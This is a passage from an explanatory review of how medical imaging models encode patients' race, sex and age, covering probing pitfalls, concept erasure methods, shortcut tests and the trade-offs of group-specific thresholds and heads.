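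Gichoya and colleagues tested several possible explanations for how networks predict race from X-rays. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, breast density with 0.54, and diagnoses with at most 0.61. Combining age, sex, disease and body build raised the AUC only to about 0.65, compared with more than 0.95 for networks that used the X-ray. The researchers note that a combination of these and other features could still explain part of the result. A recorded diagnosis also describes a disease less precisely than the image does, so a network might predict race better from the same differences between patients.

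The researchers then altered the images to locate the signal. Networks still recognised Black patients with AUCs of about 0.95 after the researchers removed the brightness information that reflects bone density. In most cases, networks performed almost as well on one ninth of the X-ray as on the whole. Performance also stayed high after a filter removed the coarse structure and left no anatomy that a person could make out. Networks did better than chance even on images of 4 by 4 pixels, which can show little beyond the outline of the body and the overall contrast. Both of these also depend on how staff took the image.

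The settings used to take and process an image are therefore another possible explanation. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays and mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias*, found in two public X-ray collections that these settings influence networks trained to predict race. This partly reflects biases in the clinical data. For example, if a hospital uses a portable bedside machine more often for patients of one group, a network could predict the group partly from the look of bedside images. Gichoya and colleagues found that networks still performed well when trained on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital site, so differences between machines can't be the whole explanation. Settings could still contribute, however, because staff can use different ones for different patients on the same machine.

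The clearest evidence for indirect cues comes from ultrasound videos of the heart. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) trained networks on videos from Stanford and tested them there and at Cedars-Sinai, another Californian hospital system. The AUC for sex was 0.93 at Stanford and 0.85 at Cedars-Sinai. For race, it was 0.71–0.74 at Stanford and 0.63–0.71 at Cedars-Sinai. When they trained on a single view of the heart at Cedars-Sinai, the AUC for race was no higher than 0.63. A simple model that used only the patients' other illnesses reached 0.62 there, so the networks may have recognised heart conditions that are more common in some groups.

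Duffy and colleagues then deliberately varied the link between race and sex in their data. In one version, half of both the White and the non-White patients were men. In the most extreme version, all the White patients were men and all the non-White patients were women, so a network could predict race by recognising sex. They did the same with age. Across these versions, the AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85. Changing the racial mix in the same way hardly affected the prediction of sex or age. The experiment shows that a network can get a high score for race by using another attribute. It does not show that the networks of Gichoya and colleagues did so on X-rays, where networks recognised race about equally well in every age group and in both sexes.

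Santos, Marzullo and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Demographic Information in X-ray Foundation Embeddings*, inferred patients' type of health insurance, as well as their age, sex and ethnicity, from the features of two foundation models. Insurance type is not itself visible in an X-ray, so the probe must have relied on correlated factors, such as age, state of health or the place of treatment.

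A pooled model that distinguishes groups partly by indirect cues, such as local habits or the illnesses that local patients have, may lose this ability at another hospital. This weakens the case for relying on the model to separate groups on its own rather than using a recorded attribute, which doesn't depend on these cues.

### Why only unseen patients count

A probe has hundreds of adjustable weights, so it can separate almost any two small groups in its training data. For example, if three patients are dots on a plane and don't all lie on one line, a straight line can separate them however they are labelled into two groups. With four dots, this is impossible for two of the sixteen possible labellings.

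Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities with Applications in Pattern Recognition*, worked out the general rule. Take *n* points in *d* dimensions in general position, which means that they have no special alignment, such as three points on a line. The share of all possible labellings that a flat boundary can separate is

2^(1−*n*) × Σₖ C(*n* − 1, *k*), with *k* running from 0 to *d*,

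where C(*n* − 1, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n* − 1. This is the same as the probability of getting at most *d* heads in *n* − 1 tosses of a fair coin. If *n* is *d* + 1 or less, there are at most *d* tosses, so the probability is 1 and every labelling is separable. If *n* is 2(*d* + 1), there are 2*d* + 1 tosses. At most *d* heads is then exactly as likely as at most *d* tails, so half of all labellings are separable.

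With 512 features, a linear probe can separate any labelling of 513 patients and half of all labellings of 1,026. The separable share falls sharply between these sizes and just beyond, from almost all random labellings at 900 patients to fewer than one in 5,000 at 1,150. PAPILA has only 420 images, so a probe could separate them perfectly by sex, or by randomly assigned labels, even if the features contained no information about either.

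In *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models*, Krug and Stober (2025) trained linear probes to sort photographs of faces into 126 combinations of race, age and gender, using features from networks trained on ImageNet. In the middle and later layers of one network, the probes classified the training photographs very accurately but did much worse on new ones. One of these layers produces about 100,000 numbers per photograph, and the probes had fewer than 15,000 photographs to learn from. Krug and Stober took the high training accuracy as a sign that the features encode the groups. But by Cover's result, probes could reach that accuracy even with uninformative features, so only the accuracy on new photographs counts as evidence.

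Testing a probe on new images is not enough if they show patients from the training set. For each brain scan, Bajar and colleagues looked for the most similar other scan in the same dataset. With AnatCL's features, the best match came from the same person 92% of the time in one dataset and 99% in the other. A probe trained on one scan of a woman could therefore classify her next scan correctly because the two scans have similar features, even if it had not learned how women's and men's brains differ in general. Bajar and colleagues prevented this by putting all of a person's scans in either the training set or the test set. With this split, AnatCL had the lowest scores for sex, although it was one of the best models for recognising individuals.

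A control task can expose both problems. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed this method for language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word a random label, trained a probe to predict these labels, and compared the accuracy with that on the real task. A probe that does well on random labels can memorise, so its success on the real task is weaker evidence about the features.

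For medical images, a researcher could give each patient a random label that all of the patient's scans share. The probe's score on the training patients then shows how well it can fit labels unrelated to the images. On new patients, its AUC should average 0.5 over repeated random labellings. A clearly higher average would mean that some patients are in both the training and test sets.

### What probes and plots can miss

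A linear probe can also underestimate how much group information the features contain. In the comparison of six image–text models, a linear probe read sex from MedCLIP's features with an AUC of only 0.59, while a small neural network reached 0.94. For race, the linear probe scored 0.45 on BioViL's features and the small network scored 0.70. The gap was smaller on the original BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO features, where Askari and Golnari found that the two kinds of probe differed by at most 0.07.

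LEACE is a concept erasure method designed to stop linear classifiers from reading an attribute. On RAD-DINO's features, it lowered the AUC of a linear probe for sex from 0.998 to 0.683, but a small neural network still reached 0.994. Almost all the information about sex was still there, in a form that a linear classifier could hardly use.

The linear probe's score is still especially relevant to splitting models by group, because a linear head can raise or lower a whole group's scores only along a direction that a linear probe could also find. If only a nonlinear probe can detect the group from the features, a shared linear head can't make this adjustment, and the recorded attribute could provide something the head lacks.

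Two-dimensional plots are less reliable than either kind of probe. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the features vary most, and a plot usually shows the first two. The features can vary little along a direction that separates the groups perfectly. Suppose patients spread over 100 units along each of the first two directions, mainly because of differences in disease and body size. Along a third direction, all the men lie near −1 and all the women near +1. The plot omits that direction and shows the sexes mixed together, while a linear probe separates them without error.

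Real features can carry group information that PCA plots don't show. In the CheXpert disease model, Glocker and colleagues saw no pattern by sex or race in PCA plots. Men and women did not differ significantly along any of the first four components, yet a probe predicted sex with an AUC above 0.90. PCA plots did not reveal the groups in the six image–text models either, and the differences between two groups' average features were small and spread over many dimensions. Santos and colleagues likewise describe the information as distributed across the whole feature vector.

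PCA reveals groups when the differences between them are large enough. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, compared the same disease model with a foundation model for chest X-rays. They tested both for differences by sex and race along the first three principal components, which mainly captured disease. Ten of twelve comparisons were significant for the foundation model and four of twelve for the disease model. A visible group difference in a PCA plot is therefore informative, but its absence is weak evidence that the groups are mixed.

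The t-SNE plots that Tan and colleagues use have a similar limitation. t-SNE is designed to place each patient near the patients with the most similar features overall. If that similarity comes mostly from disease, the plot groups patients by disease, even when a probe could predict their sex or race from the same features. In the disease model of Glocker and colleagues, t-SNE showed no obvious pattern by sex either.

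## Whether models use the group information they encode

A high probe score is evidence that a model's features contain information about a group, but it doesn't show that the disease head uses that information. For example, if the head's score stays constant along the direction that separates men from women, removing the information about sex changes no diagnosis.

Image features can also reveal a patient's group because diseases occur at different rates in different groups. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, simulated two groups of patients with different, randomly chosen frequencies of several diseases. The more diseases they included, the more accurately they could predict a patient's group from the diagnoses alone. A probe could therefore find some information about group even in features that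 encode only disease.

So we can't tell from a probe score whether group-specific models help. Several research teams have removed information about an attribute and measured how this affects the diagnosis.

### Removing an attribute from the features

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used linear residualisation in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. They fitted a linear regression that predicts each feature from the attribute, subtracted the predictions from every patient's features, and trained a new disease head on the remainder. They then compared its AUC with that of a head trained on the original features.

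For a yes-or-no attribute, the regression simply predicts each group's average. If a feature averages 0.6 in men and −0.4 in women, residualisation subtracts 0.6 from every man's value and adds 0.4 to every woman's, so both averages become zero. In general, it shifts the features of group *a* by that group's average vector **μ**ₐ. A linear head with weights *w* then gives the score

*w*·(*x* − **μ**ₐ) = *w*·*x* − *w*·**μ**ₐ.

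The last term is the same for everyone in the group. If the head's weights are fixed, residualisation therefore removes the difference in average score between groups without changing the order of patients within each group. Retraining the head can change that order.

Residualisation requires the recorded attribute of every patient, including new ones. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) requires it only for the patients used to fit the method. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess at the attribute if and only if all groups have the same average feature vector. They then derive the smallest edit, in mean squared distance, that makes the averages equal:

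r(*x*) = *x* − W⁺PW(*x* − x̄),

where x̄ is the average feature vector of all patients. The matrix W "whitens" the features, which means that it makes them uncorrelated and equally variable in every direction. After whitening, a single direction accounts for all the covariance between the features and a yes-or-no attribute, and P keeps only each patient's component along it. W⁺ converts that component back to the original scale, and the formula subtracts it. A vector of 512 features loses one dimension and keeps 511. If the attribute is available for every patient, the smallest edit is the residual from a least-squares regression plus a constant, so the two methods are closely related.

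The guarantee covers only linear classifiers and only the patients used for fitting. It also applies to the population as a whole, not to patients who share a diagnosis. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that erasing an attribute across the population conflicts with erasing it among patients who share a diagnosis whenever the attribute and the diagnosis are associated. Suppose 60% of one group and 20% of the other have a disease. A useful disease score would normally be higher on average in the first group, but erasure makes the averages equal. This is possible only if the first group scores lower among patients with the same diagnosis, which reveals the group again, or if the score no longer separates sick patients from healthy ones. In a chest X-ray test, they erased whether a patient had a chest tube, a drain that doctors use to treat a collapsed lung, but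 a classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

### What removal costs on chest X-rays

By this reasoning, removing an attribute should reduce performance the most when it is strongly associated with the disease, not when it is easiest to detect in the features. Kim and colleagues tested this on 230,697 X-rays from 60,518 patients in MIMIC-CXR. They examined 24 attributes (age, sex, race, body-mass index and 20 illnesses from hospital records), ten findings such as an enlarged heart, and six foundation models not trained on these images.

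They measured association by the odds ratio. If the odds of a finding are 1 to 1 among patients with heart failure and 1 to 2 among other patients, the odds ratio is 2. An odds ratio of 1 means no association. They averaged over the ten findings, ignoring the direction of each association, and the table shows this average converted back to an ordinary odds ratio.

| Attribute | AUC of probe | Typical odds ratio | Drop in disease AUC after removal |
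|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 1.47 | 0.018 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.775 | 1.41 | 0.015 |
| Age | Not comparable | 1.25 | 0.012 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.708 | 1.42 | 0.011 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.830 | 1.27 | 0.0015 |
| Sex | 0.942 | 1.10 | Under 0.001 |
| Smoking history | 0.649 | 1.12 | Under 0.001 |

Sex was the easiest attribute to read from the features, and removing it caused one of the smallest drops in performance. Over all 1,440 combinations of attribute, finding and model, the strength of the association explained 50.6% of the variance in the drop. Among the yes-or-no attributes, the probe score explained only another 0.6 percentage points. The order of the attributes was nearly the same in all six models, so it seems to depend more on the data than on the backbone.

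Race does not fit the pattern well. Its typical odds ratio is about the same as that of age, but removing it lowered performance only an eighth as much. Kim and colleagues suggest that race's association with the findings is concentrated in a few of them and comes largely from other illnesses. The heart failure result also needs careful interpretation, because heart failure itself produces several of the findings, such as fluid in the lungs. Removing information about heart failure therefore removes signs of disease as well as information about a group of patients.

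Each test used a new head, so a small drop in performance means a model can do without the attribute's direction. It does not prove that the original head gave that direction no weight, because a new head can sometimes use correlated features in place of the lost one. Residualisation also left nonlinear information behind, and a small neural network could still predict sex from the altered features with an AUC of 0.97 and race with 0.91. But when the researchers removed five of the attributes with a nonlinear method, sex and race still mattered least. Removing either one reduced performance about a fifth as much as removing heart failure.

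### Shortcuts and shared biology

Glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve, becomes more common with age. Both glaucoma and ageing change the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. If erasing age from its features makes a glaucoma model less accurate, the cause could be a shortcut or an overlap. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) sets out to distinguish the two. In a shortcut, age helps the model only because older patients in the data have glaucoma more often. In an overlap, the disease shifts the features in the same direction as ageing, so erasing age also erases signs of disease. Sharma considers a shortcut a fairness problem, because the model may flag healthy older people, and an overlap biologically sound.

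To test this, Sharma pairs each diseased patient with a healthy one of the same sex and within two years of age, so that age and sex do not predict the diagnosis. Sharma then retrains the head on these pairs and erases age and sex again. Erasure should still reduce performance if the information about age and sex overlaps with the information about disease, but not if the head had only been using age and sex as a shortcut.

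Removing any two directions from the features can lower accuracy slightly, so the test has a control. Sharma gives each patient the age and sex of another, randomly chosen patient, works out the erasure directions from these false records, and removes those directions instead. This is repeated for 20 random pairings, because a single pairing can mislead by chance. The excess drop is the drop in accuracy from erasing the true attributes minus the average drop from erasing the shuffled ones. In an early layer of one X-ray model, erasing the true attributes lowered accuracy by 0.023 after age matching, but erasing the shuffled ones lowered it by 0.024, so the drop is not evidence of an overlap.

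The study applied three models to retinal photographs and three to X-rays, each with two datasets or diseases, for 12 settings in total. Each range in the table covers the three models in that row. Positive numbers are losses of AUC, and negative numbers mean that erasing the true attributes reduced AUC less than erasing the shuffled ones.

| Disease and data | Cost, all patients | Excess cost, matched on age | Excess cost, matched on age and sex |
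|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, ODIR-5K | 0.008 to 0.022 | −0.001 to 0.008 | −0.0005 to 0.0009 |
| Glaucoma, PAPILA | 0.032 to 0.090 | −0.017 to −0.003 | Not tested |
| Enlarged heart, NIH X-rays | 0.016 to 0.026 | 0.002 to 0.008 | −0.0005 to 0.0002 |
| Fluid around the lungs, NIH X-rays | 0.013 to 0.022 | −0.0003 to 0.0004 | −0.0004 to 0.0004 |

Erasure lowered AUC in all 12 settings. After matching, the excess drop was never more than 0.005, which Sharma estimates is the smallest effect the test can reliably detect. Matching on age alone left a small drop for an enlarged heart in all three models, and matching on sex as well removed it. Sex can therefore matter for a particular finding even though it hardly matters on average across the ten findings Kim and colleagues examined.

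Sharma checked the test on cases with known answers. Choosing younger healthy controls for ODIR-5K widened the average age gap between sick and healthy patients from 5.3 to 9.3 years. For one model, the performance drop from erasure rose from 0.030 to 0.058, but the excess drop after age matching hardly changed, as expected if the additional drop comes from a shortcut. The test was less sensitive to an artificial overlap. When Sharma shifted the features of diseased eyes toward older age by half a standard deviation, erasure lowered performance by 0.125 across all patients, but the excess drop after matching was only 0.007. The retrained head had recovered most of the lost signal from correlated features.

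The evidence therefore favours shortcuts but does not rule out a moderate overlap. It is weakest for PAPILA, which had the largest losses. Matching left only 79 pairs, too few to match on sex as well, and one model's result ranged from a loss of 0.006 to a gain of 0.041 depending on the pairing. The estimated resolution of 0.005 comes from the larger datasets and is probably too optimistic for PAPILA.

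A shortcut in this sense is not always a mistake. If older patients at a hospital really have glaucoma more often, a model improves its average accuracy by giving them higher scores, much as a doctor takes age into account. It becomes a problem when the pattern comes from how researchers collected the data. PAPILA's healthy controls are younger than its glaucoma patients, and among the healthy eyes, the ten with the highest glaucoma scores belonged to people who were on average 15 years older than those with the ten lowest-scoring eyes. Sharma found no significant difference between the two groups of eyes in the size of the cup, the hollow in the optic disc that glaucoma enlarges.

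These tests used frozen backbones, and further training can change the result. Sharma retrained the last layers of a retinal model, RETFound, on PAPILA. Its AUC barely changed, but the correlation between glaucoma score and age in healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to 0.47–0.50. On ODIR-5K, which is larger and has a weaker link between age and glaucoma, the AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.91 and the correlation rose only from 0.11 to 0.15. A pooled model trained from scratch on a small dataset, like some that Tan and colleagues used, could therefore depend on age more than one with a frozen backbone.

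### Erasure and unequal errors

Erasing an attribute can also change which patients the model gets wrong. Askari and Golnari used LEACE to erase sex, race and age together from features of CheXpert X-rays. They then measured underdiagnosis, the share of sick patients the model labels "no finding", and compared each age group with patients aged 60 to 80.

With BiomedCLIP's features, the underdiagnosis rate among sick patients under 40 was 16.7 percentage points higher than in the comparison group. Erasure cut this gap to 5.4 points. With RAD-DINO's features, erasure cut the gap only from 13.6 points to 10.1. This may be because erasure left more nonlinear information about age in RAD-DINO's features, which the disease heads could use because they were small neural networks. After erasure, a nonlinear probe could predict age from RAD-DINO's features with an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.56 for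 BiomedCLIP's, and could still predict sex from RAD-DINO's features almost perfectly.

The opposite happened for patients aged 80 or over, whose underdiagnosis rate with BiomedCLIP went from 2.7 points below the comparison group's to 3.5 points above it. This is consistent with the model having given young people higher "no finding" scores because they are more often healthy, and with erasure having made the age groups' scores more similar. Overall AUC fell by one or two points. Askari and Golnari report the gaps but not each group's own error rate, so the gap may have narrowed partly because the comparison group did worse, and the results do not show that erasure improved fairness without doing harm.

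Kim and colleagues found no such improvement when they removed heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together. Overall AUC fell by 0.026, while the gaps between sexes and between age groups changed by only 0.0003 on average. The two studies differ in several ways.

| | Askari and Golnari | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes removed | Sex, race and age | Heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age |
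| Measure compared between groups | Underdiagnosis at a shared threshold | AUC within each group |
| Label | "No finding" | Ten findings, not including "no finding" |
| Disease head | Small neural network | Linear |
| Images | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR |

The choice of measure probably matters most. If the head's weights stay fixed, removing race by residualisation only shifts each racial group's scores, which can change error rates at a shared threshold but not any group's AUC. Kim and colleagues retrained the head, so AUC could have changed, but the average AUC gap between racial groups only went from 0.071 to 0.070. This result is close to a mathematical necessity, so it is weak evidence about how erasure affects error rates. Their models' false positive rates differed by 14 to 17 points by age and race, but the researchers tested erasure only on the AUC gaps.

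The effect of removing attributes also depends on which ones are removed. Heart failure and atrial fibrillation are illnesses, so removing them takes away useful signs of disease for every group. When Kim and colleagues removed both, the racial gap widened to 0.079.

The racial gap is also partly noise, because for each finding it is the difference between the best and worst of four groups, some of them small. Averaged over findings, the four groups' AUCs lie between 0.752 and 0.767, so no group is consistently far behind.

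### Varying how much a network encodes

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, varied how much information about age a network's features contain by changing how the backbone is trained, whereas erasure leaves the backbone unchanged. They added a second head that predicts age and used its training signal, multiplied by a scaling factor, to adjust the backbone. The features contain more information about age when the factor is positive and less when it is negative.

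Brown and colleagues trained 125 networks to detect fluid around the lungs, five for each of 25 factors. For each network, they measured how accurately a probe could predict age and how strongly the disease model's error rates varied with age. If the networks that contain more information about age are also less fair, they conclude that the unfairness comes at least partly from a shortcut.

In the original data, sick patients were about three years older than healthy ones, and the rank correlation between the probe's error and unfairness was −0.22. A larger probe error means less information about age, so the negative correlation means that more age information went with more unfairness. When the researchers dropped some patients to widen the age difference to 11 years, the correlation strengthened to −0.67. When they balanced the ages, they found no significant correlation.

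Another comparison used networks whose features predicted age about equally well, with a probe error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Error rates varied by about 1.6% per decade of age in networks trained on balanced data and by 47% in those trained on biased data. Networks with similar probe scores can therefore be almost perfectly fair or seriously unfair.

The method can also provide evidence that unfairness has another cause. A skin model detected acne less reliably in older patients, and its features encoded age, but unfairness did not vary significantly with the amount of age information. Brown and colleagues suggest other possible causes, such as acne that looks different in older people or less reliable labels. This evidence is weak, though, because the correlation was −0.18, close to the −0.22 that was taken as evidence of a shortcut on chest X-rays.

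Among similar models, those that encode more group information can also be less fair. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained thousands of networks on MIMIC-CXR and found that those whose features revealed more about a group also had larger gaps in error rates. The correlation ranged from 0.59 for sex and a collapsed lung to 0.82 for age and "no finding". Each correlation compares networks trained for the same task on the same data, whereas Brown and colleagues found a sharp contrast when they changed the data, and Kim and colleagues compared different attributes. The correlations are therefore compatible with the earlier finding that a single probe score does not indicate how unfair a model is. They also do not prove that encoding causes the gaps, because some training settings may increase both.

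Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on X-rays from other hospitals. Methods that remove shortcuts had narrowed the gaps at the original hospital with little loss of AUC, but the gaps did not reliably stay narrow at the new ones. In 5 of 16 combinations of disease and attribute, networks that were fairer at the original hospital tended to be less fair elsewhere. Choosing the network whose features encoded the least information about the group gave smaller gaps at new hospitals than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the original hospital. A model can therefore lose its fairness at a hospital where the images look different or the link between group and disease differs.

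### Why hiding the group does not guarantee fairness

Petersen and colleagues argue that features that reveal nothing about the group are neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness.

If the features have the same distribution in every group, the model must give each group the same share of positive predictions. Suppose 30% of one group and 10% of another have a disease. A perfect classifier would give positive predictions to 30% of the first group and 10% of the second, so it could not meet this requirement. For any model that does, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points, the difference in prevalence.

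A weaker requirement is that the features match only among patients with the same diagnosis. This leads to equal error rates, but it generally prevents the predicted risks from being accurate in both groups. It can also hide differences in severity. If sick patients in one group tend to have more advanced disease, the network can match the two groups' features only by giving some of those patients the same features as less sick patients in the other group. The group then affects how the backbone processes an image, even though a probe can no longer detect it in the features. Invariance therefore does not guarantee equal treatment, and developers can equalise error rates directly without it.

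Petersen and colleagues add that encoding group information might even help. A recorded category such as race or gender is coarse and partly social, while a network could learn only the physical characteristics that matter for the disease and represent them on a continuous scale. They call this highly idealised. If it holds for some disease, a pooled model could serve patients who fall between categories better than separate models.

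### What this implies for splitting

Removing an attribute measures how much accuracy a pooled model loses without group information. A large loss is no argument for splitting the model by group, because splitting can only add what the model does not already get from that information. The heads that Sharma tested lost accuracy because they had been using age. They already gave older patients higher scores, which is in effect what a group threshold would do. On PAPILA, recorded age still improved the prediction when Sharma combined it with the glaucoma score, but that may only be because the study's controls were younger.

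Splitting a model by group does not remove shortcuts either. If a dataset contains too many older patients with a disease, a separate head for older patients will learn that inflated frequency. At a shared threshold, it will still flag too many healthy older people. Balancing the data, as Brown and colleagues did, addresses the cause more directly. The results of Yang and colleagues also suggest that a hospital should test a split model on its own patients, even if the model was fair where it was trained.

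A model can encode an attribute that it doesn't use and that is irrelevant to the best prediction. Sex may be such an attribute for many findings on chest X-rays. Removing it hardly worsens predictions. If a finding is about equally common in men and women and looks the same in both, training separate models would only leave each with less data.

But a small drop in performance after erasure supports only the first half of that condition. In the earlier example of moles, colour should count more in younger patients and border more in older ones. Suppose that malignant moles are equally common at every age, that colour and border have the same distribution in both groups, and that a separate feature encodes the patient's age. Erasing that feature does not harm a shared linear head, because the head could use it only to raise or lower all the older patients' scores by the same amount, which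 would not improve its predictions. Separate heads would still rank the moles better, because each could give colour and border the right weights for its own group.

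## Group thresholds, heads and networks tested against a pooled model

Separate heads can correct the ranking within a group, as in the mole example. If a pooled model already ranks patients equally well in every group, a separate threshold for each group may be enough.

### Race differences in ranking and in error rates

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, examined 133 models using 702,206 images from ten public datasets. Each model is a linear head on frozen features from one of 13 public backbones. Of the models, 117 detect one of 13 findings on chest X-rays, and the other 16 detect skin cancer or glaucoma. The researchers gave each model a single threshold for all patients, set to catch 80% of the positive validation images.

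For each model, they took the difference between the race groups with the highest and lowest values. This difference would be above zero even if the model did equally well on all groups, because each group's value is only an estimate, so they also calculated the difference expected by chance. The table shows the results for the chest X-ray models at the two hospitals that record race.

| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
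|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant race difference in AUC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Median difference in AUC (expected by chance) | 0.060 (0.046) | 0.034 (0.033) |
| Models with a significant race difference in false positive rate | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median difference in false positive rate (expected by chance) | 0.118 (0.038) | 0.059 (0.029) |

At one hospital, the race group with the most false positives typically had 12 more per 100 X-rays without the finding than the group with the fewest. At the other hospital, the difference was typically 6 per 100.

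These results don't rule out differences in how well the models rank each race. A difference in AUC typically had to exceed 0.082 on MIMIC-CXR, or 0.065 on CheXpert, to count as significant even before correction for the number of tests. To check the test, the researchers added noise to one group's scores. When this produced a typical AUC difference of 0.042, the test detected it only about a quarter of the time. Most of the gains and losses from splitting in the trials of Tan and colleagues were smaller than 0.042.

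When the hospitals' data were merged, by contrast, 40 of the 117 models had significant race differences in AUC. All the Hispanic or Latino test patients came from MIMIC-CXR, and about three quarters of the Asian ones came from CheXpert, so an apparent difference between races in the merged data can be a difference between hospitals. Splitting a model by race on such data would also partly split it by hospital.

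Age differences are harder to correct with thresholds, because a new threshold cannot change AUC. Within hospitals, AUC differed significantly between age bands in 64 of the 117 chest X-ray models. For sex, AUC differed significantly in only one of five datasets, mostly for an enlarged heart. None of the eight skin-lesion models showed a significant AUC difference by age, although Tan and colleagues found a 13-point gap on HAM10000. The test included only 351 lesions from patients aged 80 or over, so it could have missed a sizeable gap.

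### How shifted scores produce unequal errors

Suppose that in group A, healthy patients' scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 and sick patients' scores follow one centred on 1.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. In group B, both curves lie 0.35 higher. The distance between sick and healthy patients is the same, so the AUC is 0.86 in both groups. With a shared threshold of 0.65, the error rates differ:

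| | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 26% |
| Group B | 88% | 38% |

Raising group B's threshold to 1.00 makes its two rates the same as group A's, without any retraining.

The scores from Lotfinia and colleagues' models fit this pattern fairly well. On MIMIC-CXR, the race group with the lowest false positive rate also had the lowest true positive rate in 60 models, compared with about 29 expected by chance. Among patients under 40, the models typically gave false positives on 13% of X-rays for Hispanic or Latino patients and 28% for White patients, but caught 50% of findings for Hispanic or Latino patients and 70% for White patients. Hispanic or Latino patients had more missed findings and White patients had more false alarms, so neither group is simply worse off.

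A group threshold can help here even if the features encode race. By the redundancy argument, a linear head that can infer the group from the features can already raise or lower that group's scores. But ordinary training sets this shift to minimise average loss, which may not equalise error rates. A group threshold can be set for a different aim without adding any information about the patient. If the head infers the group poorly, its scores may also overestimate or underestimate risk, and a group threshold can correct for that.

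The size of the difference in false positive rate may depend little on how clearly the features reveal race. Glocker and colleagues found that features from a backbone with random weights revealed less about race than those from trained backbones. Yet within hospitals, the median difference was 0.093 for an untrained backbone, compared with 0.092 for the public backbones and 0.096 for backbones trained on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial category.

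Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that hospitals examine the threshold before retraining a model. They did not test any remedy, so their results don't show whether separate thresholds would remove the differences without harming any group.

### The cost of equal error rates

Group thresholds can do harm when a disease is more common in one group. Suppose 10% of group A and 20% of group B have the disease, and the images separate sick from healthy patients as well as they did in the last example. The model gives accurate risks, and doctors follow up anyone with a risk above 20%. This cut-off makes sense if missing a sick patient is four times as bad as a false alarm. The table compares this cut-off with group thresholds that give both groups a true positive rate of 69% and a false positive rate of 16%.

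| Per 1,000 patients | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, same risk cut-off | 42 | 89 |
| Group A, equal error rates | 31 | 143 |
| Group B, same risk cut-off | 45 | 181 |
| Group B, equal error rates | 62 | 127 |

Equalizing error rates leaves both groups worse off if one missed case is as bad as four false alarms. Group A has 11 fewer missed cases, equivalent to 44 false alarms, but 54 more false alarms. Group B has 54 fewer false alarms but 17 more missed cases, equivalent to 68 false alarms. Doctors would now follow up a group A patient with a 14% risk but not a group B patient with a 26% risk.

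Group thresholds can help if the predicted risk is too high or too low in one group. A hospital can check by taking patients whose predicted risk is about 20% and finding the share in each group who have the disease. If the share is 20% in one group and 35% in the other, a lower threshold for the second group corrects for the underestimate.

That check relies on accurate labels. Suppose doctors missed 50 of the 200 sick patients in group B, and the records list them as healthy. With the equal error rates above, the model correctly flags about 35 of the 50, but each one counts as a false positive, so the group's false positive rate appears to be 19% instead of 16%. If the hospital raises the group's threshold to close this apparent gap, it will miss more disease in a group that doctors already underdiagnose. Lotfinia and colleagues treat a finding as absent if the label does not mention it,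 so similar errors could account for some of the differences they measured.

Setting a threshold on a small group adds uncertainty. If a hospital uses only 50 sick patients to set a threshold for an 80% true positive rate, the rate among new patients has a standard error of almost six percentage points.

A threshold may also stop working at another hospital. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), an earlier version of the study by Yang and colleagues, splits the gap between groups' false positive rates at a new hospital into the gap at the original hospital and the change in each group's rate. If both rates rise by five points, the gap stays the same, but if only one rises, thresholds that gave equal rates at the first hospital produce a gap at the second.

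### Removing attributes and adding them back

Gao, Hao and Zhou (2024) used group thresholds in *FairREAD*. They trained networks on CheXpert to detect four conditions and compared eight groups defined by sex, race and age. FairREAD trains a backbone to remove these attributes from the image features, then uses the recorded attributes to rescale the features. Unlike a threshold, this rescaling can give a sign of disease more weight in one group than in another. The method aims to discard misleading cues from the image while keeping useful information about the patient's sex, race and age.

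Gao and colleagues gave every model in the comparison a separate threshold for each group, set where the true positive and true negative rates were closest. The table includes FCRO, which only removes the attributes, and FairAdaBN, which gives each group its own normalisation settings throughout the network. The figures are averages over the four conditions, and each gap is the largest difference between groups.

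| Model | AUC | AUC gap | Error-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.819 | 0.096 | 0.168 |
| FCRO | 0.788 | 0.092 | 0.162 |
| FairAdaBN | 0.826 | 0.091 | 0.141 |
| FairREAD | 0.839 | 0.076 | 0.129 |

FairREAD had a higher AUC than the pooled model for all four conditions. But FairREAD also has extra layers, and the comparison does not include a version with those layers and no recorded attributes, so the attributes may not have caused the gain. Gao and colleagues also selected the training images to exaggerate the differences between groups, which may make the benefit larger than it would be on ordinary data.

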